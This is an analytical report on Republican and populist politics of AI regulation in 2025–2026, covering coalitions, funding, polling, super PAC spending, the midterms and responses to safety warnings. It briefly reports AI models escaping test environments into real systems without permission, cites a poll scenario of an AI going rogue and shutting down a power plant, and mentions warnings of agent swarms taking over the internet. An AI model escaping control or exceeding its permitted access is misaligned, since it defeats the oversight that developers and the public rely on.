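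Even if the order mentions only weapons and hacking, an official who disliked a model's political answers could delay its approval and blame biosecurity. The government had already used its power against an AI company in an unrelated dispute. Gizmodo reports that the administration declared Anthropic a risk to the defense supply chain after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic had wanted to exclude domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Conservatives who trust Trump with a veto over AI models may not trust a Democratic president with it. A written standard, deadlines and a right to appeal in court would reduce the danger, but these are easier to put in a statute than in a letter.

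A president can't create a licensing system for private companies by executive order alone, because he needs authority from Congress. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act to make developers report their safety tests, but that law would be harder to use to justify making them wait for permission. The signers were in effect asking Trump for a stronger version of the Biden order he had revoked. Any company that objected to the new order could sue, and the next president could cancel it.

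The letter's signers praised Trump's "strong, principled, and pragmatic leadership" and argued that America First meant protecting Americans first. Allen had explained the reasoning behind such flattery to Woolf months earlier. He thought that people look to politicians for signals about whom to trust, and that Trump was signaling that the technology companies were the good guys. A letter from loyal supporters shows other Trump voters that they can disagree with him on this one subject.

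The letter got limited results. Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI had already agreed to give the government early access to their best models for security reviews, and the order Trump signed within weeks kept such reviews voluntary. Axios had reported that even officials who supported testing had backed away from approval. Daniel Schiff, who studies AI policy at Purdue University, doubted the letter would change much by itself. He told WCBM that the coalition behind it mattered more, because it had money and could work in the states, fund candidates and talk to church groups.

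### Bannon and Sanders at the Pro-Human Assembly

Bannon and Bernie Sanders, the socialist senator from Vermont, both spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September 2026. The Future of Life Institute hosted the event, and several hundred people came, according to Stan's *Hit the brakes* (2026). *美国左右翼罕见同台* (2026), an advance report from the Chinese news site 观察者网, said that those who had confirmed they would attend included Marsha Blackburn, AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler, and Walter Kim, who leads the National Association of Evangelicals.

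Sanders warned that AI could eliminate tens of millions of jobs, and he blamed Congress under both parties for doing nothing. "When you are racing towards a cliff, you hit the brakes," he said. Bannon spoke after him and made a similar attack on the power of the technology industry. Their arguments about jobs and oligarchs were nearly the same.

Their proposals were much harder to combine. Earlier that month Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, had announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. It would also pause the development of more advanced AI until a new federal regulator had safety rules and a system for reviewing models. Bannon thought Congress would take too long and said, "This is going to have to be executive action."

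Sanders and Bannon disagreed most sharply about China. Sanders asked Trump to use a summit with President Xi Jinping the following week to negotiate a treaty that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence in both countries. Bannon wanted the United States to "quarantine" its whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party before writing domestic rules. He wanted to end chip sales to China, chip smuggling and Chinese use of American technology.

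Sanders and Bannon were both trying to answer the objection that Republican senators such as Joni Ernst raise most often, that China would keep developing AI if America slowed down. Sanders's answer is to get China to agree to stop too, which depends on China wanting a deal and on finding a way to check that it keeps its word. Bannon's answer is to keep China from catching up, so that America can be careful without falling behind. This depends on stopping chip smugglers and on China failing to make enough good chips itself.

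The treaty addresses the risk of losing control of AI more directly than restricting chips does. A model that escaped from a Chinese laboratory would be as dangerous as one that escaped from California, and a shortage of chips would only delay it. But if China secretly broke the treaty, the United States could be the only country that had slowed down. A negotiator might combine the two ideas by offering China access to chips in return for a pause that inspectors could verify. Bannon ruled that out when he said there should be no free ride on American technology.

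Sanders had also spent part of the year treating Chinese researchers as partners, which Bannon seems unlikely to do. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* describes a panel where one speaker, Xue, called the race between the two countries an "inaccurate narrative" and said they shared an interest in safety research.

Sanders and the Humans First signers both wanted Trump to act, but they also took different tones toward him. The signers had tried to persuade him with praise, while Sanders told the Assembly that the president's "ignorance" about AI was "truly embarrassing". After Sanders's speech, a Republican considering joining the coalition could easily decide that it was a campaign against the president.

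Javaid and Huo (2026), in *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI*, judged the two men's proposals "far apart". The event still let Sanders show that fear of AI was not only a progressive cause, and Bannon that it was not only a conservative one, because neither had to vote on the other's plan. The next day Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, also backed a pause on advanced AI, which gave Sanders's side another vote in the Senate, where Bannon has no vote.

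### Who built and paid for the movement

If David Sacks's complaint about a "Doomer Industrial Complex" were applied to the populist right, it would mean that AI safety organizations created this movement or bought it. The evidence for these two claims is very different.

The Future of Life Institute did much of the organizing. It published the October statement. Its New Orleans agenda, *Keep The Future Human* (2026), opens with a preamble labeled as the institute's own work, and the declaration that Bannon signed opens with the same preamble. Max Tegmark, the institute's founder and chair, helped coordinate the declaration, according to AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). The institute lists both the declaration and the Assembly among its projects on its website.

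The Future of Life Institute also spent money on the public campaign. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), its announcement of the declaration, described an advertising effort of up to $8 million in five states. Much of the institute's wealth comes from the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin, whose gift made possible a $25 million grant program that the institute announced in 2021.

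The Humans First letter is also linked to the institute through Jason Van Beek, who works there and signed it. His signature doesn't show that the institute funds Humans First, whose funding remains unknown. Axios, Gizmodo and the Washington Examiner all covered the letter without naming the group's donors.

Tax records do not yet show whether the Future of Life Institute has funded Humans First. Grantable, a site that compiles US charity filings, shows 12 grants worth $6.3 million from the institute in 2024 and does not mention Humans First. Those grants came more than a year before the letter, so they would not include a later payment.

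Neither organization appears to have answered the funding charge directly. The closest thing to a reply is Hardin's announcement, in which the institute presented the declaration as defining the goals of a movement already emerging from a backlash against Silicon Valley. That description is self-interested, but the institute has been open about its own part. Although it kept the guest list for the New Orleans meeting secret beforehand, it then put its name on the result.

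The activists' history supports the institute's account. Allen published his book two years before the superintelligence statement, and Bannon was warning about the singularity on his podcast during the moratorium fight. Sacks and his allies can fairly say that the institute gave these men a stage and some of their wording, but they have a much weaker case that it gave them their beliefs. If the institute had been dictating Bannon's lines, he probably would not have demanded a technological quarantine of China minutes after Sanders asked for a treaty, especially since Tegmark had spoken on Sanders's panel with the Chinese scientists.

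The pastors and local activists who signed the Humans First letter are harder to judge because most had no public record on AI before 2026. Some may have held these views for years, and others may have signed because Kremer or a friend asked them. The institute's tax filings for 2025 and 2026 should show whether it gave Humans First money directly, since American charities have to list the organizations they fund. A donation that passed through another group would be much harder to trace.

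## Republican voters, campaign money and the 2026 elections

Republican politicians have more reason to listen to Steve Bannon and Humans First if Republican voters agree with them and vote accordingly. Most Republican voters want AI regulated, but far fewer seem to treat it as a priority. In the 2026 campaign, candidates argued much more about data centers and electricity bills than about the dangers of frontier models.

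### Polls on AI rules

Two groups that opposed the moratorium polled voters on it in 2025. The Institute for Family Studies published *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin*, and Common Sense Media published *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*. Two later polls asked about AI rules in general shortly before the 2026 elections. They were *Trump and AI* (2026), whose published results name no sponsor, and Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

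| Poll | Date and sample | Question | Republicans | All voters or adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Institute for Family Studies**, with YouGov | 18 June 2025; 763 people who voted in 2024 | For or against a bill in Congress to "block states from regulating A.I. for ten years"? | Trump voters opposed by more than 20 points | 55% oppose, 18% support, 27% not sure |
| **Common Sense Media** | 2025; 1,022 voters | Should Congress stop states from regulating AI, when this could roll back protections for children online? | 68% no | 70% no |
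| ***Trump and AI*** | 15–16 September 2026; 1,007 likely voters, online | "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?" | 73% safety, 18% innovation | 76% safety, 12% innovation |
| **Navigator Research** | Early October 2026; national survey | More or less regulation of AI? | 61% more | 66% more, 12% less |

The Institute for Family Studies asked the fairest question about the moratorium because it left out arguments for either side, such as that the ban might weaken protections for children or that Congress might later write a national law. More than a quarter of respondents were unsure, and Trump voters were unsure more often than Kamala Harris voters. Common Sense Media included its own best argument in its question, so its 68 percent figure mostly measures how Republicans respond to an appeal about children. When Steve Scalise tried to add preemption to the defense bill in November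 2025, the Institute for Family Studies polled voters on that too, and they again opposed it by about three to one.

The two 2026 polls also differ in ways that probably affected the answers. Respondents could choose "safety" over "innovation" without giving anything up, while conservatives usually dislike "more regulation". It is therefore more impressive that 61 percent of Republicans still chose more regulation, although Navigator is a progressive polling project. Republicans remain less keen than Democrats, 74 percent of whom wanted more regulation. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) finds an earlier partisan gap in surveys from 2022 and 2023, in which Republican local officials showed significantly less support for regulating AI, including for rules to make AI systems safe, robust and fair.

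In May 2026 the industry-backed, pro-AI campaign group Leading the Future found in its own poll that 60 percent of Republican voters viewed AI positively, according to Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* (2026). This is consistent with the other polls, because people can like a technology and still want it regulated. Even among Americans who told Navigator that they love AI, 57 percent wanted more regulation.

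### How much voters care, and about what

Navigator also asked people to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share choosing AI tripled from 7 percent in December 2025 to 21 percent in October 2026, about the same share as chose crime or taxes. But 61 percent chose inflation and the cost of living, 44 percent chose jobs and the economy, and 41 percent chose healthcare. A senator therefore risks less by ignoring AI than by ignoring grocery prices.

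Republicans also seem reluctant to blame Trump. In *Trump and AI*, 40 percent of them approved of his AI policy, 18 percent disapproved and the rest were unsure. Since 73 percent put safety ahead of innovation, at least 55 percent both preferred safety and did not disapprove of Trump's AI policy, even though he opposes most AI regulation. Some of them may not know his position. Among Republicans, 42 percent thought he put innovation first, 28 percent thought he put safety first and 30 percent couldn't say. His 40 percent approval on AI is still well below the 77 percent of Republicans who approved of his work as president, so he may have more support left to lose on AI than he has lost so far.

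It is harder to tell how many of these voters are thinking of catastrophic risk. Navigator asked people to pick their top two concerns about AI from a list, and 44 percent picked its impact on safety and security. That option combined cyberattacks, scams, dangerous weapons and AI threatening humanity, so the result doesn't separate people worried about scams from people worried about extinction. Thirty-five percent picked the economy, including job losses, and the same share picked harms to society, such as fake content and dependence on AI.

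Politico asked about catastrophe more directly in a September 2026 poll, which Goddard (2026) describes in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*. Sixty-three percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They were split on whether the country should accept falling behind to reduce that risk, and Trump's voters were especially likely to want to keep a lead over China. Conservatives, like Republican senators, hesitate when the possible drawbacks of slowing down come up.

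Rules that don't require slowing AI development may win public support more easily. In June 2026, 68 percent of Americans supported a formal review process for advanced AI models, according to KPRC AM 950's *Bipartisan Support For Tighter AI Regulation* (2026). Humans First had asked Trump for something close to this a month earlier, although a review would not necessarily include the power to refuse approval.

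The best comparison between catastrophic risk and other worries is in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026), based on a survey of almost 6,200 voters for the Institute for Family Studies. The survey described five ways an AI system could do harm and asked whether the company responsible should face major fines or penalties.

| What the AI did | Voters who wanted major penalties |
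|---|---|
| Persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide | 70% |
| Gave instructions to a terrorist | 70% |
| Went rogue and shut down a power plant | 69% |
| Caused a major error in a legal case | 58% |
| Gave a student incorrect help with studying | 43% |

Voters judged the two catastrophes about as harshly as the suicide, although politicians talk far more about children. Toscano and Stone also surveyed Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee and Utah separately, and voters in these Republican states tended to want penalties for such disasters slightly more often than the national average. Those voters include Democrats, and punishing a company after a disaster is easier to support than requiring every developer to submit to tests beforehand. Still, the result suggests that voters would understand a Republican legislator who talked about power plants and terrorists.

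### Experiments with candidates and arguments

Toscano and Stone ran an experiment to test whether a candidate's position on AI would change anyone's vote, which an ordinary poll can't show. They asked respondents to suppose that either the Democratic or the Republican candidate in their district supported one of three policies: making AI companies liable for harming children, limiting state AI laws, or speeding up permits for power plants that serve data centers. Respondents then said whether this would make them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. The party and policy were assigned at random, so people asked about a Republican who wanted to limit state AI laws were, on average, much like those asked about a Republican who favored liability.

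Trump voters became more likely to support a Republican who favored liability for harm to children. In the 17 states that Trump won most heavily, they turned strongly against a Republican who supported preemption, but in the most Democratic states they liked such a candidate more.

This makes sense if conservatives mainly care which government writes the rules. Federal preemption would take power from a Republican-run legislature in Louisiana, but in California it would take power from the people who passed SB 53. Senator Daines of Montana reasoned similarly when he worried about what California would do. This is awkward for an alliance over catastrophic risk, because support for state AI laws in Republican states may not extend to the frontier AI laws that Democratic states have passed.

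Faster permits for power plants barely mattered to Republicans at the start of 2026. Toscano and Stone found at most a very small penalty in Republican states, and suggested that this could change if electricity bills rose. The title of the institute's summary, *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, fits the results on preemption much better than those on power plants.

Toscano and Stone warned that people are poor judges of what would change their vote. Toscano also campaigns on the subject and signed the Humans First letter four months after publishing the survey. For people worried about catastrophic risk, the larger gap is that none of the three positions concerned frontier models, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a Republican senator campaigned on mandatory testing.

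Survey respondents also read statements by five well-known people without being told who had made them. Sixty percent of voters agreed with Pope Leo XIV's call for developers to "cultivate moral discernment," and 44 percent agreed with Hawley's claim that AI works against "the working man" and installs a rich elite. Fewer agreed with Sam Altman on scientific progress (38 percent), David Sacks on cutting red tape (35 percent) or Marc Andreessen on the moral obligation to develop AI (32 percent, with 31 percent disagreeing).

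Hawley's populism did better than the tech right's optimism, but the Pope's statement is so mild that few people could object to it. These figures also cover all voters, not just Republicans. Because the researchers hid the names, they didn't test how the speaker's identity affects support for an argument. To learn whether Republicans would accept frontier AI testing if Bannon proposed it but not if a Berkeley scientist did, a pollster would have to show people the same proposal under both names.

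### Two campaign networks

In August 2025, a group that included Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, pledged $200 million to two new super PACs, Woolf reported. A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates.

The larger effort, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and one national standard that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and Brockman and his wife gave another $25 million, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). The group supports Republicans through an arm called American Mission and Democrats through one called Think Big.

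A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards, and its Republican arm is Defending Our Values. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave the network $1 million, and that Anthropic has given millions to a related nonprofit on the condition that it not use the money for elections.

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, and more than 40% of it went to one Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future attacked Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent more to defend him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so neither network could claim that voters had chosen its policy.

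Leading the Future did better in Republican primaries. In March 2026 it backed three House candidates in Texas and North Carolina with at least $500,000 each, and all three won, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). Two more of its candidates won in Georgia in May. WFMD reported that the network had also pledged $2 million for Senate races in Louisiana, Montana and Oklahoma. The table shows some of each network's spending on Republicans.

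| Race | Republican | Network | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Georgia, 10th and 1st House districts** | Houston Gaines, Jim Kingston | Leading the Future | $1.1 million for both | Both won their primaries |
| **Kentucky, Senate** | Andy Barr | Leading the Future | $750,000 announced | Won his primary |
| **Montana, 1st House district** | Aaron Flint | Leading the Future | About $590,000 | Conceded in November |
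| **South Carolina, Senate** | Darline Graham | Leading the Future, with a pro-data-center super PAC | $4.8 million | Lost in November |
| **Nebraska, Senate** | Pete Ricketts | Public First | About $274,000 | Won in November |
| **Florida, 25th House district** | Scott Singer | Public First | About $857,000 | Lost in November |

The primary victories don't show that Republicans voted for light regulation. Leading the Future mostly chose districts where the Republican nominee was likely to win in November, and Trump had already endorsed some of its candidates, including Flint, according to Fox News. The group also avoided the subject in its advertising. The Texas Tribune (2026) described an American Mission ad that promoted Chris Gober, a House candidate, as a "Trump conservative" and "MAGA warrior". The ad mentioned technology investment that would help "defeat China" but never explicitly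 mentioned AI, so it could also have appealed to voters who shared Bannon's views on AI.

The cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, Fairshake, boasted of winning about 92 percent of its races in 2026. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, showed that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favorite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Because Fairshake mostly backed probable winners, its high win rate is weak evidence that its money or its cause won any votes. Members of Congress may still fear a group that can spend millions against them in a primary.

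### "Data Center Darline"

The AI industry's largest spending in a competitive general election was in South Carolina. American Mission and Building the Future, a super PAC that supports data centers, spent $4.8 million on behalf of Senator Darline Graham, a Republican. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and beat her 51.1 percent to 46.7 percent.

Andrews's ads presented Graham as a puppet of Trump who cared more about promoting his data center than about lowering voters' living expenses, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). The industry's money helped her case because she could cite it as evidence of whom Graham served. Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant who works on AI issues, told Newsweek that the whole election was about "costs and corruption", and that voters saw data center builders collecting tax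 breaks while their own electricity bills rose.

This attack is fairly close to Bannon's complaint about oligarchs, and a populist Republican could have made most of it. It has nothing to do with whether a model could escape its developer or help someone build a weapon. It is also hard to know how many votes the nickname changed, because Republicans lost races across the country that night, including in places where no AI super PAC had spent much.

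Republicans backed by the safety side had mixed results. Ricketts won in Nebraska, but Singer lost in Florida to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat whom Leading the Future had supported. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans that either network backed in the closest races lost. Public First called the night "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". The industry did waste a lot of money, but the safety side's support couldn't protect Singer from the national mood either.

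Leading the Future seems to have noticed voters' mood early. By Sledge's count, only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future finished the campaign with just over $20 million unspent.

### What voters rejected in November

Republicans lost their majorities in both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. Newsweek had scored every member from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster), and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the next morning were boosters. That proportion means little without the share of boosters among the Republicans who kept their seats. Incumbents in close districts would have been the first to lose in a bad year for the party, whatever they thought of AI.

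Several Republicans who had moved toward voters' views on data centers also lost. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio had sponsored a bill to keep the cost of new power lines and plants off household bills, but it failed to pass. He lost to Sherrod Brown, who ran an ad about a giant data center in the state and accused Husted of giving away $2.5 billion to data-center companies. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott announced a data-center moratorium in September, saying "Texans must come first". His opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called it a scam that he would probably lift after the election. She won, and he lifted the moratorium, according to *Texas Lifts Short-Lived Data Center Moratorium Despite Clear Public Opposition* (Hawking, 2026).

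The local ballot measures are better evidence, because voters were deciding about data centers, not choosing between parties. *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) reports that voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 such measures across 10 states. In a Gallup survey in May, seven in ten Americans opposed building an AI data center in their own community. Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on ads against data centers, nearly twice the $79 million that AI super PACs spent on congressional races all cycle. In August, Trump responded to the opposition by writing that communities should refuse data centers only if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor".

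People who voted against a data center mostly talked about electricity bills, water and noise. Those problems would be the same whether the building trained a dangerous model or stored photos. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen thinks the backlash also came partly from resentment of AI itself, including the industry's own talk of automating jobs and perhaps killing everyone. He may be right about some voters, but ballots don't record voters' reasons, and a company could satisfy many opponents by paying for its own power plant.

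Republican and Democratic lawmakers had similar average scores from Newsweek on AI safety, regulation, jobs and national security. They were far apart only on data centers, which Republicans tended to support and Democrats to oppose. A campaign that treats the November votes as a mandate for frontier regulation would therefore tie that regulation to data centers, the most partisan of the issues Newsweek scored.

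### Hawley's data-center moratorium

The week after the election, Josh Hawley became the first Republican senator to call for a federal data-center moratorium. It was on a list he posted of things for Senate Republicans to do in their last six weeks in the majority. The list also included defunding Planned Parenthood, suspending the gas tax, funding rural hospitals and passing the SAVE America Act, but not his own bill on testing frontier models. VoteWiser's *Josh Hawley* reproduces the list from the *Washington Examiner*.

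Hawley's spokesperson said the data-center moratorium should last until Congress guaranteed that data centers would not raise people's electricity rates. This position follows from his earlier bills. In February he and Richard Blumenthal proposed the GRID Act, which would make data centers supply their own power, and in September he introduced a bill against special tax breaks for them. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) quotes the economist Matt Hasan, who thought Hawley had found a real problem but called a national halt "a blunt and economically costly response".

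A halt to data center construction would probably slow the development of frontier models, since training them takes enormous computing power. Some people worried about catastrophic risk might support it for that reason alone. But companies could keep using the data centers they already have or build new ones abroad, and the halt wouldn't require them to test models or report accidents. Once Congress had protected electricity customers, construction would resume even if the models had become more dangerous.

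Hawley's possible Republican allies want less than he does. Roger Marshall of Kansas said in July that he would "certainly support" local data-center moratoriums because people in his state were "on fire", but a local moratorium is a much smaller step than a national one. Husted, who worked on protecting ratepayers, has lost his seat. Democrats are more promising partners. On 17 November, leading and incoming House Democrats called for a national data-center moratorium, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York had introduced a bill in March that would pause construction while Congress writes rules for AI itself. Hawley could vote for the same pause as Sanders but disagree with him about when to end it.

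## Would separating catastrophic risk from speech policy win over the right?

Josh Hawley and Bernie Sanders can both vote to stop building data centers without saying anything about dangerous models. People worried about catastrophic risk need Republicans to vote for rules on the models themselves. Separation, the strategy of keeping speech policy out of those rules, rests on an argument with four premises:

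1. Conservatives resist AI safety largely because they associate it with censorship.
2. Legislators can draft catastrophic-risk policy, and advocates can argue for it, without any speech policy.
3. Conservatives would then judge the policy on security, families and their distrust of large technology companies.
4. Enough of them would support it to pass laws.

Supporters have mostly acted on this argument rather than writing it out. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a July press release, comes closest to stating it. In it, five advocates endorse a bill requiring AI companies to be able to shut down their models. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute calls this ability "a national security necessity", and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI wants humans to "remain the ones who can say stop". The five discuss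 hacking, weapons and loss of control, but none mentions bias or misinformation.

Zvi Mowshowitz advises saying openly what a good bill is for, which fits the strategy too, though he would also offer people with other concerns their own reasons to back it. But the moratorium's defeat could also support the opposite conclusion, that a bill passes when its sponsors add other people's causes to it. Blackburn's draft and the Pro-Human Declaration are both closer to that approach.

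Trump and his adviser David Sacks deny that advanced AI poses a catastrophic risk at all, so even a bill that leaves out speech policy would address a problem they don't believe exists.

### The warnings of September 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and entered real computer systems without permission. Both companies paused some of their testing while they added safeguards, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

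Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, after three years doing research at the two companies. He wrote on X that the people building AI believed "it could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives expressed this fear more openly in private than in the press. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

Two of his former colleagues publicly agreed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10 percent and said the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another research lead there, wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, found the warnings frightening but "impossible to validate or appraise".

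The heads of the companies then asked for a slowdown. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in a 12 September essay that he worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could be able to take over the whole internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that American competitive pressure did not justify recklessness. *AISN #81*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, described a surge of public attention to AI risk (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

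These warnings are a good test of the premise about censorship because they were about extinction and runaway agents, and neither Coxon nor Amodei asked anyone to moderate content. If the association with censorship were the main thing keeping conservatives away from AI safety, Republican leaders should have found this version of it easier to accept.

### How Republican leaders responded

Trump answered in posts on 14 September that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a "HOAX". ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he blamed a conspiracy against AI and data centers, which he said made only China happy. He asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. Stocks had slipped that morning because investors feared a slower AI buildout.

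The same day, Trump phoned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at a technology conference in Los Angeles. Trump assured the audience over speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over". Basu (2026) argues in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump now sees the AI boom as his own achievement and the safety campaign as an attempt to take it from him. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts had already suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" linked to the election season and growing competition from open-source AI.

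Mike Johnson, the House Speaker, was calmer but no more willing to legislate. On 13 September he said that people had to "resist Congress jumping in and imposing some sort of emergency moratorium" (Phifer, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*, 2026). He meant a halt to AI development, not a ban on state laws. Two days later he told reporters that companies could "self-police" and that America would lose its edge over China if it halted development. Before a White House meeting with AI executives on 29 September, he said of possible guardrails, "I hope it's voluntary" (Political Wire, *Mike Johnson Hopes AI Guardrails Are 'Voluntary'*, 2026). He thought the companies could see "the handwriting on the wall" and would want to reassure investors and the public.

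Senate Republicans were more open to regulation. John Thune, the majority leader, broadly praised Trump's approach but said that at least "light touch" regulation would eventually be needed, according to Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026). He was writing a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, but doubted that it would gain support. Thom Tillis, the only senator who voted to keep the moratorium in 2025, objected to the word "hoax". He wanted the industry to start "a kind of Manhattan Project" to work out its own rules, some of which Congress could then write into law.

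The table sets out the main reasons these Republicans and three of their colleagues gave that month.

| Republican | Position | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Donald Trump** | No new rules | China, economic growth, suspicion of those giving the warnings |
| **David Sacks** | The alarm is manufactured | The election, competition from open-source AI |
| **Mike Johnson** | Voluntary measures | China, innovation |
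| **John Thune** | "Light touch" rules eventually | Some regulation will be necessary |
| **Thom Tillis** | Industry rules first, then perhaps a law | Companies should work out the rules they need |
| **Rick Scott and Joni Ernst** | Wary of slowing down | China |
| **Josh Hawley** | Federal testing and liability | Rogue agents, distrust of the companies |

Press accounts of these statements contain no complaint about censorship. The leaders who resisted regulation talked about China and growth, or suspected those giving the warnings of bad faith. This is substantial evidence against the premise that conservatives resist AI safety mainly because of concerns about speech, at least for Republican leaders and frontier models.

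A defender of the premise could reply that the association with censorship comes from the people giving the warnings. Sacks says that the "Doomer Industrial Complex" includes former Biden officials, and a Republican who remembers the fight over content moderation may distrust them whatever they are now warning about. But Elon Musk was also calling for more government oversight of AI, and his support did not move Trump either. Musk bought Twitter after complaining that it restricted speech too much, so he is among the people in the industry least likely to remind a conservative of censorship.

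The premise fits other settings better. The Media Research Center and House Judiciary Republicans attacked AI safety as censorship, and in his December 2025 order, Trump accused states of forcing ideological bias into models. Separating catastrophic risk from speech policy could therefore help defend a state law against the charge that it is "woke". It would do much less to persuade someone like Ernst, who fears losing to China.

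Johnson's remarks suggest that separating safety rules from a halt to AI development might matter more to him than separating them from speech policy. He attacked a halt, which Hawley's testing bill, the FRONTIER Act and the shutdown bill would not require. But Amodei was asking for a slowdown and Sanders for a pause in the same week, and a busy legislator could easily assume that every safety proposal would slow the industry. Advocates who want Republican votes for testing may need to keep it apart from proposals to pause. That still might not persuade Johnson, who preferred voluntary measures even when nobody was proposing a halt.

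### Distrust of the companies

The argument for separation assumes that distrust of large technology companies will push conservatives toward regulating them. It did in the moratorium fight, but in September 2026 it also gave conservatives a reason to dismiss warnings about catastrophic risk.

Trump thought it suspicious that executives were asking for rules that would hurt them. VandeHei and Allen report a more cynical theory from critics of Anthropic and OpenAI, who say the companies exaggerate how powerful their products are in order to raise their own value and get regulation that only large, established firms can afford. Vance had raised a similar suspicion in Paris. If that theory is right, a populist who dislikes the companies should vote against the safety bill they are asking for.

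Coxon is hard to dismiss as a source of self-interested hype, because he left Anthropic while it was preparing to sell shares to the public and accused it of gambling with people's lives. Amodei and Altman are easier to suspect, but a conservative doesn't have to decide whether they are sincere. An independent test should show whether the danger is real or they are exaggerating it to sell their products. Hawley's bill works whether or not anyone trusts the companies, which may be why he could distrust them and still take the danger seriously.

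Trump is personally close to some of the companies' leaders. Huang, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta stood with him at the briefing after the meeting on 29 September. Bannon's supporters see such men as oligarchs, but Trump treats them as partners in a national project. A campaign against Big Tech would therefore attract the populists but annoy the president they support.

### The White House's position on testing

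Trump's posts are a poor guide to what his administration has done about dangerous models. According to Axios, most people in the White House believed in May 2026 that America would win the AI race by keeping regulation light, but officials were also considering ways to increase oversight as stronger models appeared. Some supported testing but not the pre-release approval that Humans First wanted. Trump's order a few weeks later made federal reviews voluntary.

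On 12 June the Commerce Department issued Anthropic an export-control directive, a much harsher method. According to Lieu, the California Democrat behind the shutdown bill, the directive forced the company's two most powerful models offline after officials concluded that their safeguards would not prevent catastrophic cyberattacks. ABC News, however, describes a temporary ban on one advanced model. Lieu complained that export law, which is meant to keep sensitive goods and technology out of foreign hands, gave officials no defined risk thresholds and no option between inaction and a complete shutdown.

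Within weeks, the administration had told companies that reviews were optional and had shut down one company's best products for not being safe enough. In September Trump cited his government's dealings with Anthropic as proof that no new law was needed. He wrote that the government had stopped the company from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things and already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the industry.

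Hawley described this as favorably as he could, telling Roll Call that the administration was already doing some testing informally. He said he was glad of it but wanted "a little more process around it" so that it would continue. A voluntary program depends on the president's interest and the companies' goodwill, and either could disappear.

The meeting on 29 September produced a promise that companies would police themselves. Trump and Johnson described the pact but didn't release its text, and *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) reported that it raised questions about enforcement. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported that Johnson offered "steady hands" and no legislation.

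Trump was more open to rules when he could make them with China. After Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). In its account of the meeting, China said AI should stay "always under human control".

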